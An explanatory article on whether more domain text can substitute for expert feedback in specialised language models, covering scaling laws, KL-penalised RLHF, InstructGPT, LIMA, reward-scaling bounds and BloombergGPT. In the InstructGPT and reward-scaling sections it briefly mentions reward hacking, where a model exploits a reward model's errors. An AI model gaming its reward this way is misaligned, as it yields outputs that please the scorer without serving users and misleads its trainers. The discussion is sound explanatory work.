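# Can more training data replace expert feedback in specialised AI models?

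## What more data and expert feedback each change in a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. ChatGPT and similar assistants write by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text, and repeating. Developers first train these models on a broad mixture of text. A specialised model is a general model developed further for use in medicine, law, finance or another field where experts can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

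Developers can improve a specialised model by gathering more text from the field or by paying specialists to judge the model's output. Text costs less than specialists' time, so developers would save money if enough text made the specialists' feedback unnecessary. Whether it does depends on what text and feedback each change in the model.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers cut a very large collection into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over it. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might follow. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did follow becomes slightly more probable. Nobody labels anything. The quantity that the procedure lowers is the next-token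 loss:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the text, x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave that token, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum Σ runs over all positions. The loss would be zero for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 for one that gave every correct token a probability of one half.

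Continued pretraining applies the same procedure, with the same loss, to an existing general model (the base model), using text from one field. For example, in *Pre-train or Annotate?*, Bai, Ritter and Xu (2021) further trained RoBERTa, a general model from 2019, on about a billion tokens of laboratory procedures, chemical patents and cooking recipes. The run took 95 hours on rented chips and cost around $800.

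Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a different kind of text. The training set consists of pairs, each with a prompt x and an answer y that somebody wrote or chose for the purpose, and training lowers the average of −ln p(y | x). The model still learns by imitation, but from answers that someone judged worth imitating.

After that, many developers train the model on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely.

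### What ten times more text does to the loss

The next-token loss falls with more text in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because real text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

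The 2022 paper's constants were off because the fitting procedure stopped too early and the results were rounded. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) extracted 240 data points from one of the original figures and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term comes to 0.081 and the data term to 0.075, and the total loss is 1.974. Training the same model on 14 trillion tokens would shrink the data term by a factor of 10^0.3658, or 2.32, to 0.032. The loss would fall by 0.043, or about 2%, to 1.931. Another tenfold increase would reduce the loss by a further 0.018, and no amount of text would bring a model of this size below 1.899.

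A two per cent improvement compounds over many tokens. In a passage of 500 tokens, a gain of 0.043 nats per token makes the whole passage roughly two billion times more probable under the model. This counts against the argument that data has stopped mattering.

The shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact figures. The same calculation gives a fall of 0.068 with the 2022 constants, instead of 0.043. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had to fit new constants for a different text collection, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that predicts held-out results with smaller errors in most cases. However, the 2022 fitting method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

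The term most relevant to expert feedback is E, which contains all the unpredictability of the text, including the part that comes from disagreement between authors. If cardiologists and lifestyle journalists answer the same question differently, their disagreement adds to E, and neither more text nor a larger model can reduce it.

### One question with two answers

Suppose that many texts answer the same question, such as what to do about a sore knee. In 70% of them the author gives general advice, and in 30% the author gives the answer that specialists prefer. Treat each answer as a single token, and let g be the probability that the model puts on the general one. Its average loss is

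−0.7 ln g − 0.3 ln(1 − g)

and this is lowest at g = 0.7, where it equals 0.611. The best possible predictor of these texts gives general advice 70% of the time.

More text brings the model closer to that split but does not change the split itself. The share of general answers in a random sample of n texts typically differs from the true share by about √(0.7 × 0.3/n), the standard error. With 100 texts, this is 0.046, so the model might easily learn 65% or 75%. With 10,000 texts, it is 0.0046, so the model will almost certainly learn a share within about one percentage point of 70%.

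A model that gave the specialist answer 76% of the time would have a loss of 1.081 on these texts, against 0.611 for a model that reproduced their 70/30 split. The model that specialists would prefer is therefore worse by the measure that pretraining uses, and continued training on the same mixture would move it back towards 70/30.

Feedback works on a different quantity. Let specialists give a reward r(y) of 1 to their preferred answer and 0 to the general one. Training that maximised the reward and nothing else would end with all probability on the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe how this collapse ruins the fluency and variety of a language model's output. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, p0, and look for the model p that maximises

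J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p0(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and p0 are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the original model.

The best p has a simple form. Define

q(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around gives r(y) = β ln[Z q(y)/p0(y)], and putting that into J(p) leaves

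J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The first term does not depend on p. The second term, which is subtracted, is β times the divergence of p from q. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The optimum is therefore q, so the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). This result is standard, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for models that act over many steps.

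With β = 0.5, the factor for the specialist answer is exp(2) = 7.39. Its weight becomes 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.217, while the general answer keeps its weight of 0.7. The specialist answer's probability therefore rises from 30% to 2.217/(2.217 + 0.7) = 76%, with no new text about knees. A stronger penalty of β = 1 would raise the probability to only 54%, and a weaker one of β = 0.25 would raise it to 96%.

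The formula favours whichever answer the raters prefer, even if they are wrong. If the raters are laypeople who prefer the general advice, the same training with β = 0.5 raises its probability from 70% to about 95%. Because the reward multiplies an answer's existing probability, it does little for an answer that the base model hardly ever gives. One that starts at 0.1% ends at 0.7%, and one that starts at zero stays at zero. Training on the field's text therefore has to make the specialist answer likely enough before a specialist's approval can do much to promote it. Real training is more complicated than this example with two answers and an exact optimum, since a reward model only approximates what people prefer, and the model being trained can exploit its mistakes.

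### The case for text alone

The example is biased towards its conclusion, though, because its texts are anonymous and nobody has commented on them. Real articles carry bylines and affiliations, forum readers vote answers up and down, editors publish corrections, and somebody usually replies to bad advice to say that it is bad. A model that predicts the next token from everything before it can learn from these signs of who wrote a text and how others judged it.

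Suppose the sore-knee texts have bylines, and 35 in every 100 are by specialists. Of those 35, 27 contain the specialist answer, compared with only 3 of the other 65, so the overall split is still 70/30. But if a user begins the prompt with a specialist's byline, the model now follows the split among specialists' texts and gives the specialist answer 27/35, or 77%, of the time. This is slightly better than the result from the reward, and no specialist has reviewed the model's outputs. A developer could get the same effect by training only on the specialists' texts. More data helps here, too, because it makes the estimate of 27/35 more precise and supplies enough examples of the rarer clues.

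*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applies this idea by scoring each segment of the pretraining text, putting a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and later asking the trained model to continue from the "good" marker. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses readers' votes instead. The team took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair readers had scored higher. The models got steadily better at detecting answers that contain planted errors or drift off the topic. The larger ones also improved, on a growing number of tests, at recognising correct answers to questions in mathematics, programming and science. When the team used the model as a starting point for ordinary preference training, scores on their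 in-house evaluations rose by 4% to 8%.

A model trained only on people's work can also outperform those people, depending on how it picks its answers. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, that a model which reproduces a mixture of people's answers cannot on average beat the best of them. But a user can make the model choose its most probable answer nearly every time, which amounts to a majority vote among those people. The team's chess model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, played at around 1,500 when sampled this way.

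Text can therefore do a good deal more than the 70/30 example suggests, but how much more depends on the field. The chess result requires weak players to make different mistakes, so that a majority vote cancels them out. The texts about knees share a habit of giving general advice, so a majority vote over them would return that advice every time.

Bylines and votes help only where they track what specialists think. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and all three became less helpful. The researchers suspect that Reddit users reward visibility, humour and community norms along with usefulness. Wang's group found a milder version of this problem. At 800,000 pairs per site, votes from StackExchange, where many voters know the subject, trained better preference models than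 votes from Reddit or Quora. They also found no improvement with scale on tests of subjective preference, which they attributed partly to raters who like longer or richer answers. Expert judgement in a profession involves both correctness and preference. A drug dose is right or wrong, but whether an answer suits a particular patient or client is closer to a preference.

Old votes also apply only to old answers, so a forum archive contains many judgements of human mistakes but none of the new mistakes a later model will make. In his online textbook on preference training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert stresses that judgements work best when people give them on outputs of the model being trained, since each model has its own patterns.

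### From raw text to automatic checks

Several kinds of training material fall between unlabelled text and expert feedback. Developers use most of them, often in the same project.

| Material | What the developer gets | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Passages from the field | Only the choice of what to include |
| Text with votes, bylines or corrections | Passages with a trace of approval | Readers and editors, some time ago |
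| Expert demonstrations | Good answers to set prompts | The specialist who writes them |
| Ratings and rankings | A score for one output, or an order among several | A person who reads the outputs |
| Written corrections | An output with its faults repaired | A person who edits it |
| Rubrics | Weighted criteria for one question | The author of the criteria, and whoever applies them |
| Laboratory measurements | A measured property of, say, a designed protein | The experiment |
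| Automatic checks | Pass or fail from a test suite or known answer | The author of the tests |

Rankings are popular because, as Lambert notes, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators commonly mark a pair of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Developers then usually discard most of this detail and record only which answer was preferred. Even when both answers are wrong, the model still learns something from the less wrong one.

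Published prices for ordinary annotators are low. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) collect figures of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference in *Balancing the Budget*. They paid about $0.002 per demonstration and $0.001 per preference when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced the data instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts a human-checked preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Specialists presumably cost much more, and a commercial contract adds overhead. Lambert treats $500,000 as a smaller order.

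The simplest distinction is that someone who writes for other readers supplies data, while someone who judges a model's output supplies feedback. Some material fits both categories. A demonstration is text, and training treats it as text, but a specialist wrote it to show the model what good work looks like. A correction is feedback when the specialist makes it and becomes a demonstration once it enters a fine-tuning set. Banerjee and colleagues used each human ranking twice, first to train the model to imitate the winning answers and then to train it on the comparison.

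Filtering can also make data harder to distinguish from feedback. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, selected medical and mathematical text with a classifier trained on 500,000 examples that another language model had scored. The selected text looks like ordinary data, but every document in it was judged for quality, although not by a doctor or mathematician.

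### What a fair test needs

Data can replace feedback if a developer who spends less on specialists and uses the savings to buy text ends up with an equally good model. To test this, experimenters need to train versions of one base model on several amounts of text from the field, combining each amount with several amounts of expert feedback. They then give every version the same task, score it with the same measure, preferably one that other specialists apply, and report what the text and the feedback each cost. Comparing two finished products, one with more data and one with more feedback, can't test the claim because the products will differ in many other ways.

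Bai and colleagues' 2021 experiment comes closest to such a grid. They built a program to find the names of substances, equipment and actions in scientific procedures, and compared spending $700, $1,500 or $2,300 on pretraining, on hand-labelled sentences, or on both. The results for chemical patents, where they started with labelled laboratory articles, show the pattern. The scores are F1, which has a maximum of 100 and is lowered by both missed names and false alarms.

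| Budget | All on labels | $620 on pretraining, the rest on labels |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 93.3 (1,166 sentences) | 91.1 (133 sentences) |
| $1,500 | 94.1 (2,500 sentences) | 94.7 (1,466 sentences) |
| $2,300 | 94.8 (3,833 sentences) | 95.2 (2,800 sentences) |

Spending the whole budget on labels worked best when money was short, and a mixture worked best when there was more of it. Leaving out labels entirely was not the best choice at any budget. The study's design remains much more useful than its result, which is outdated as evidence about today's assistants because the models were tiny, the annotators were undergraduates paid $13 an hour, and they labelled sentences instead of judging a model's answers.

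Later budget studies compared other types of data. Raghavendra and colleagues tested ways of splitting a budget between demonstrations and preferences in over 1,000 training runs. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend most of the money on preferences, provided that a small share, even under 10%, went to demonstrations first. Banerjee and colleagues compared human preferences, at an estimated $1.30 a pair, with preferences that a language model generated for one or two cents. On helpfulness, machine preferences matched or beat human ones at every budget up to $1,000. The best human source overtook them only at $13,000, and then for only two models out of three. On summarising, it never caught up. These results matter for anyone who pays for ordinary annotation, but the annotators were not specialists, and another language model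 judged the results, which may have favoured machine-generated data.

A grid also needs more than two levels of each ingredient, because rankings can change with scale. In Ostapenko and colleagues' medical runs, model-rephrased text was the better choice at small scale and filtered web text at large scale. Some levels should be close to zero. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) reports that replacing just 125 of 5,000 machine-made examples with human ones reliably improved models for fact-checking and question answering. A test that compared only "no experts" with "experts everywhere" would miss this kind of effect.

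Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, shows what one could do with a full set of measurements. He fine-tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters from 15 different points in its pretraining and fitted

L(p, f) = (A p^−α + G) f^−β + E

where p is now the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning data, and A, α, β and E are fitted constants as before. G is what he calls the transfer gap: the part that would remain inside the brackets even after unlimited pretraining, and that only more fine-tuning data can shrink. It came out at 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and at 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world, about which no existing text could have taught the model anything. Both quantities in Barnett's study are text, and the loss is next-token loss. Put expert judgements in the place of f and a specialist's verdict in the place of the loss, and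 a G near zero would mean that text can stand in for the experts, while a large one would mean that it cannot.

Known cost is the hardest condition to meet. The same spending on experts can produce very different results. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) reports a win rate of 22.1% when everything was labelled and 7.9% when $100 was spent on randomly assigned experts. A method that chose the questions and experts carefully came close to the full-labelling result for the same $100. The cost of pretraining is hard to assign to a single task because one run can serve many. Bai's team spent $620 on pretraining, which is expensive compared with $80 worth of labels if it serves one program, but comes to $62 per program if ten share it.

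## InstructGPT: human rankings against a model a hundred times larger

The claim that scale does not teach a language model to be helpful goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict internet text, and used people's demonstrations and rankings to turn it into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 with over a hundred times as many parameters.

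The researchers asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, a plausible continuation if the prompt had come from a web page of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed, but the failure clearly had little to do with missing knowledge.

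### Demonstrations, rankings and a penalty for drifting

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, did the human part of the work.

| Step | What the contractors did | Training prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrote a good answer to each prompt | 12,725 | A model that imitates the contractors' answers |
| Reward modelling | Ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt | 33,207 | A model that predicts the contractors' preferences |
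| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | InstructGPT |

The contractors also wrote most of the prompts for the first step, because few customers sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT supplied most of the prompts for the second step and all of those for the third.

During supervised fine-tuning, the next-token loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a reason to stop. The team made 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept improving. As in the sore-knee example, the answers people liked best did not come from the model with the lowest loss.

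The reward model had 6 billion parameters. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each ranking, training lowers

loss = −(1/C) Σ ln s(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where C is the number of pairs in the ranking, y_w is the preferred answer in a pair, y_l is the other one, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, s is one half and the pair contributes 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the pair contributes 0.13, and if it puts the wrong answer two points ahead, 2.13. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

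Rankings are an efficient way to collect pairs. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the team had roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. However, pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt at the same time.

In the last step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model p to raise

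average of [r(x, y) − β ln(p(y|x)/p0(y|x))] + γ × average of ln p(z)

Here y is the model's answer to prompt x, p0 is the supervised model from the first step, and z is a passage from the pretraining text. The previous section analysed the part in square brackets, which is the reward with a penalty for drifting. The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, weighted by γ.

The team added this last term because training on rankings alone made the model worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the damage, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the drift penalty did not work as well. So even the best-known success of human feedback needed ordinary text during the feedback stage to keep the model from losing what it had learned.

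### What the contractors preferred

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time.

Prompting narrowed this gap without any further training. When GPT-3 received a prompt containing examples of how to follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. Because the reward model was trained on the contractors' rankings, those rankings helped GPT-3 a little, too.

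The preferred model was also more accurate in some respects. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model behind the headline result, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer in medicine or law could easily end up with an assistant that people like better but that is no more truthful.

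In the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. They concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, and that putting more resources into it was more worthwhile than training larger models, at least for their customers' requests.

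### A million examples from public task collections

Another experiment by the same team comes closer to testing data against feedback than the comparison between a small and a large model does. The team fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Each copy saw about a million examples. The contractors then compared each model's answers with those of the supervised model from the first step.

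| Version of GPT-3 | Additional training | Preferred over the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | About 1 million public examples | 26.8 ± 2% |
| FLAN | About 1 million public examples | 29.8 ± 2% |
| Supervised model | 12,725 prompts with demonstrations | 50%, by definition |
| InstructGPT | The same demonstrations, then rankings on 33,207 prompts | 73.4 ± 2% |

In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 version 79 ± 4%. The million examples helped, since both versions did better than plain GPT-3, but they did only as well as GPT-3 did when given a good prompt.

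The supervised model in the table also beat both rivals, with no rankings and about one eightieth as many examples, so the result is not a clear win for feedback over data. Its examples were closer to what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which public collections favour because a program can grade them, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also suspect that the public collections contained too narrow a range of inputs.

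A large part of the gap between FLAN and InstructGPT therefore came from choosing better data, before anyone ranked outputs. The further rise from 50% to 73.4% came with the rankings, but it is not purely an effect of feedback, because the reinforcement learning also used tens of thousands of additional customer prompts. To separate the two, the team would have needed a model fine-tuned on a million demonstrations written for customers' own prompts, which nobody in this experiment paid for. Such a model might have caught up with InstructGPT.

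The result rules out a crude version of the argument for data, that any large collection of relevant-looking examples will do. A law firm whose lawyers mostly need memos could fine-tune a model on a million bar exam questions and end up with the same mismatch as FLAN, between the training examples and the work users need done.

### Contractors instead of specialists

The headline result compares models with different numbers of parameters, not models trained on different amounts of text. Ouyang's team never trained GPT-3 on ten times more text, or on the text of a particular profession, so we can't infer from their experiment what either would have achieved.

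InstructGPT's human feedback came from contractors rather than experts. OpenAI selected them with a screening test that covered sensitive content, agreement with the researchers' rankings and the ability to write careful answers. It also generally told them to skip any evaluation they lacked the expertise to make. This was sensible for a general assistant, but it removed the questions on which a specialist's feedback would differ from a layperson's.

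Most of the judges came from the same pool of contractors who had produced the training data, which favours a model trained to please them. The team checked for this bias by hiring other contractors from the same vendors who had produced no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In another check, reward models predicted the preferences of contractors they had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of unfamiliar contractors with 69.6%. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the preferences of a few individuals. However, all the contractors worked for the same kind of vendor and followed instructions from the same researchers, so the checks are weak evidence about what a cardiologist would prefer.

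The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had just one labeller, to save money. Their feedback may also have taught the model unwanted habits along with good judgement. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, and the researchers suspect this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

### How few examples are enough?

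A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Meta and several universities, challenged the idea that a helpful assistant needs tens of thousands of human judgements. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, without rankings or reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, then the strongest model, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. To explain this, Zhou's team proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

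The team then tested quantity separately by fine-tuning a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many forum answers, and the scores stayed flat. Removing the quality filters at a fixed size of 2,000 examples lowered scores by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also seemed to help. The original 1,000 examples lacked conversations, and adding only 30 raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

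LIMA is a weaker argument against human feedback than it seems. The 43% and 65% include ties, and the competing assistants started from different base models, so a better base model could explain some of LIMA's success. Preparing the 1,000 examples also took a lot of human judgement. The team took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, picked stories from Reddit by hand, and wrote 200 of the answers themselves. They chose the final version of the model by reading its output, because the version with the lowest next-token loss gave worse answers. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that writing such examples takes a lot of effort, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

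The hypothesis was vague about what counts as knowledge and what counts as style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest computer program that can reach a given score on a task with access to a pretrained model. The length includes any examples, prompts or extra parameters in the program, but not the pretrained model itself.

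A program of just 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, a model with openly released weights and training data, to 72.2% on primary-school arithmetic problems. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models tested had exceeded 29.6%. Raising Olmo3-32B's accuracy further, to 78.4%, took about 151 kilobytes, and no larger program did substantially better. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. Critics, including Lambert, had objected that a few examples rarely get the most out of a model. These results partly answer them by showing that a few examples can unlock good performance, even if excellent performance takes far more.

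Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the finished program, not the work of finding it, which matters to a developer who wants to save on experts. They could try many candidates because software graded every attempt at these tasks. A specialist's preferences about something like a treatment plan might also fit into a few kilobytes, but somebody would still have to work out what those kilobytes should contain. The hypothesis may also have limits. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), much of the difference between a base model and an assistant lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but reasoning ability may be less superficial.

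### What each further comparison adds

LIMA's plateau concerned demonstrations. For rankings, early evidence of diminishing returns came from *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which found that larger and more varied data improved the reward model, but that RLHF as a whole scaled less efficiently than pretraining. More data could even lower performance, as it did in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

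*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for these returns. Suppose the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the others, so the model can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers.

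Let Z be the best candidate's advantage over an average answer, or zero if no candidate is above average. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding terms for all the candidates, and each of those terms averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

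and the t that makes the right-hand side smallest turns this into

average gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

A similar argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) if the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point is at most K. The smaller of the two limits applies. A developer with few comparisons should therefore keep the model close to its starting point, because further drift mostly exploits the reward model's errors (reward hacking).

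The group tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The gain closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. On this curve, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds 87% as much as going from 600 to 6,000 did, but takes ten times as many new comparisons, so each one adds about one eleventh as much. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better for the same model when the labels were noisy. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest run covered two prompts. Some of the early gain may therefore come from covering more topics.

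If specialists' judgements follow a similar curve, most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand comparisons. A project might well be able to drop most of the rest, but using no specialists at all would hurt the model much more.

These returns also depend on which answers people judge. The derivation assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without any knowledge of their quality. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, instead use the model's current uncertainty to choose the pairs. For each prompt, their system at Google DeepMind writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict the winner of every pair, and the system requests a judgement on the pair where their predictions vary most. After every 64 judgements, it updates the reward model and the language model.

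This method needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The team expects the advantage to reach a thousandfold at a million judgements, but that figure comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. The tenfold reduction is impressive on its own, and it matters most where judgements are expensive.

Other methods reportedly need fewer comparisons, but they may not save experts time. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 comparisons that used the best of 16 answers trained a reward model as accurate as one trained on 8,192 comparisons with two answers each. That is a quarter as many comparisons but twice as many answers (32,768 instead of 16,384), so a doctor who had to find the best of each 16 would have twice as much to read. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that a method using the level of agreement between annotators matched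 a standard reward model on one benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several opinions on a pair, so the saving in working hours is likely to be smaller, if there is one at all.

Forum votes can also reduce the number of new judgements needed. Wang and colleagues trained their StackExchange model further on sets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preferences. The votes helped most when there were few human preferences, with gains of over 10% on some tests.

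Hardly any of the newest evidence on returns uses human judgments collected for the study. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the labels in Aouad's experiments. Asghari's team used a simulator trained on real human choices both to give the feedback and to judge the result, a more extreme version of InstructGPT's problem of relying on a single pool. A simulated judge can easily supply 300,000 verdicts, but these studies measure how quickly a model learns that judge's preferences, which a specialist might not share. Outsiders have little human data to check the results against. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

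## Language models trained on the text of finance and medicine

A company that owns a large archive can train a model on it instead of paying people for rankings. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, tried this with a 50-billion-parameter language model that it pretrained from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*).

The team collected over 700 billion tokens and used 569 billion of them. The collection included 363 billion tokens classified as financial, but about four fifths of these came from web pages on sites that Bloomberg had identified as financially relevant. Company filings contributed 14 billion tokens and Bloomberg's own writing only 5 billion. The other half of the collection came from public sources that many developers use, such as Wikipedia, books and general web pages.

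### What BloombergGPT beat

BloombergGPT beat three openly released general models on four of five public financial tests: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). On the fifth test, which involved finding names in financial agreements, it came second, a fraction of a point behind GPT-NeoX.

BloombergGPT's biggest leads over general models came on Bloomberg's internal tests of whether a model could tell if a text was good, bad or neutral news for a company. This takes some understanding of finance, because investors may welcome 10,000 job cuts that most readers would call bad news. On news stories, BloombergGPT reached an F1 score of 79.6, while the general models scored between 14 and 21.

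Those low scores are suspicious, because random guessing among three labels would score about 33 or more. The general models were probably misinterpreting the task, perhaps giving nearly every story the same label. The prompt contained five worked examples but no explanation that "positive" meant good for investors' confidence. Training on Bloomberg's text evidently helped, but a clearer prompt might have helped too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BloombergGPT's pretraining data probably included many of the test documents, without their labels.

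The experiment did not include a second model of the same size trained on 569 billion tokens of general text, so it does not settle whether the financial text explains BloombergGPT's results. Half of BloombergGPT's training text was financial, but it also differed from the models it was compared with in size, amount of training text and tokenisation.

### GPT-4 on the same tasks

Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues gave the public tests to two OpenAI models that had no special training in finance (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, 2023). They also included small models that other researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples of a single task. The table gives F1 scores, except for questions about earnings reports, where it gives the percentage of correct answers.

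| Task | Best of the three older general models | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment about a particular target | 53 | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Relations in company filings | – | – | 30 | 47 | 56 |
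| Questions about earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

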